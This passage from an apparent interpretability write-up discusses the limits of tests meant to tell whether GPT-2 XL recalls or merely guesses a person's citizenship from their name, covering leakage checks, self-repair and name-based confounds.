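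If D stays well above the German name's value even after the leakage check, the test has missed a path. Heads outside the chosen set may be reading the name, or attention to the name may matter in a way that is hidden when attention weights are held fixed. This is a real risk for the invented people, since blocking late attention to such names hardly affected GPT-2 XL's guesses.

Even a clean result may not show whether the model looked up or guessed the citizenship of one Japanese citizen with a Japanese name. The later part may contain both a stored fact and a guess, and both favour "Japan". Success with the Brazilians would show that the model can store a citizenship that contradicts the name, but not that it stored this person's citizenship. The same problem arises with Thomas Ong, whose surname also suggests the right country.

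Self-repair also varies so much between prompts that a conclusion about one person would require testing many paraphrases of the prompt. The model answers correctly about people whose names suggest the wrong country only if they are fairly famous, so the balance between the routes may differ for less familiar people.
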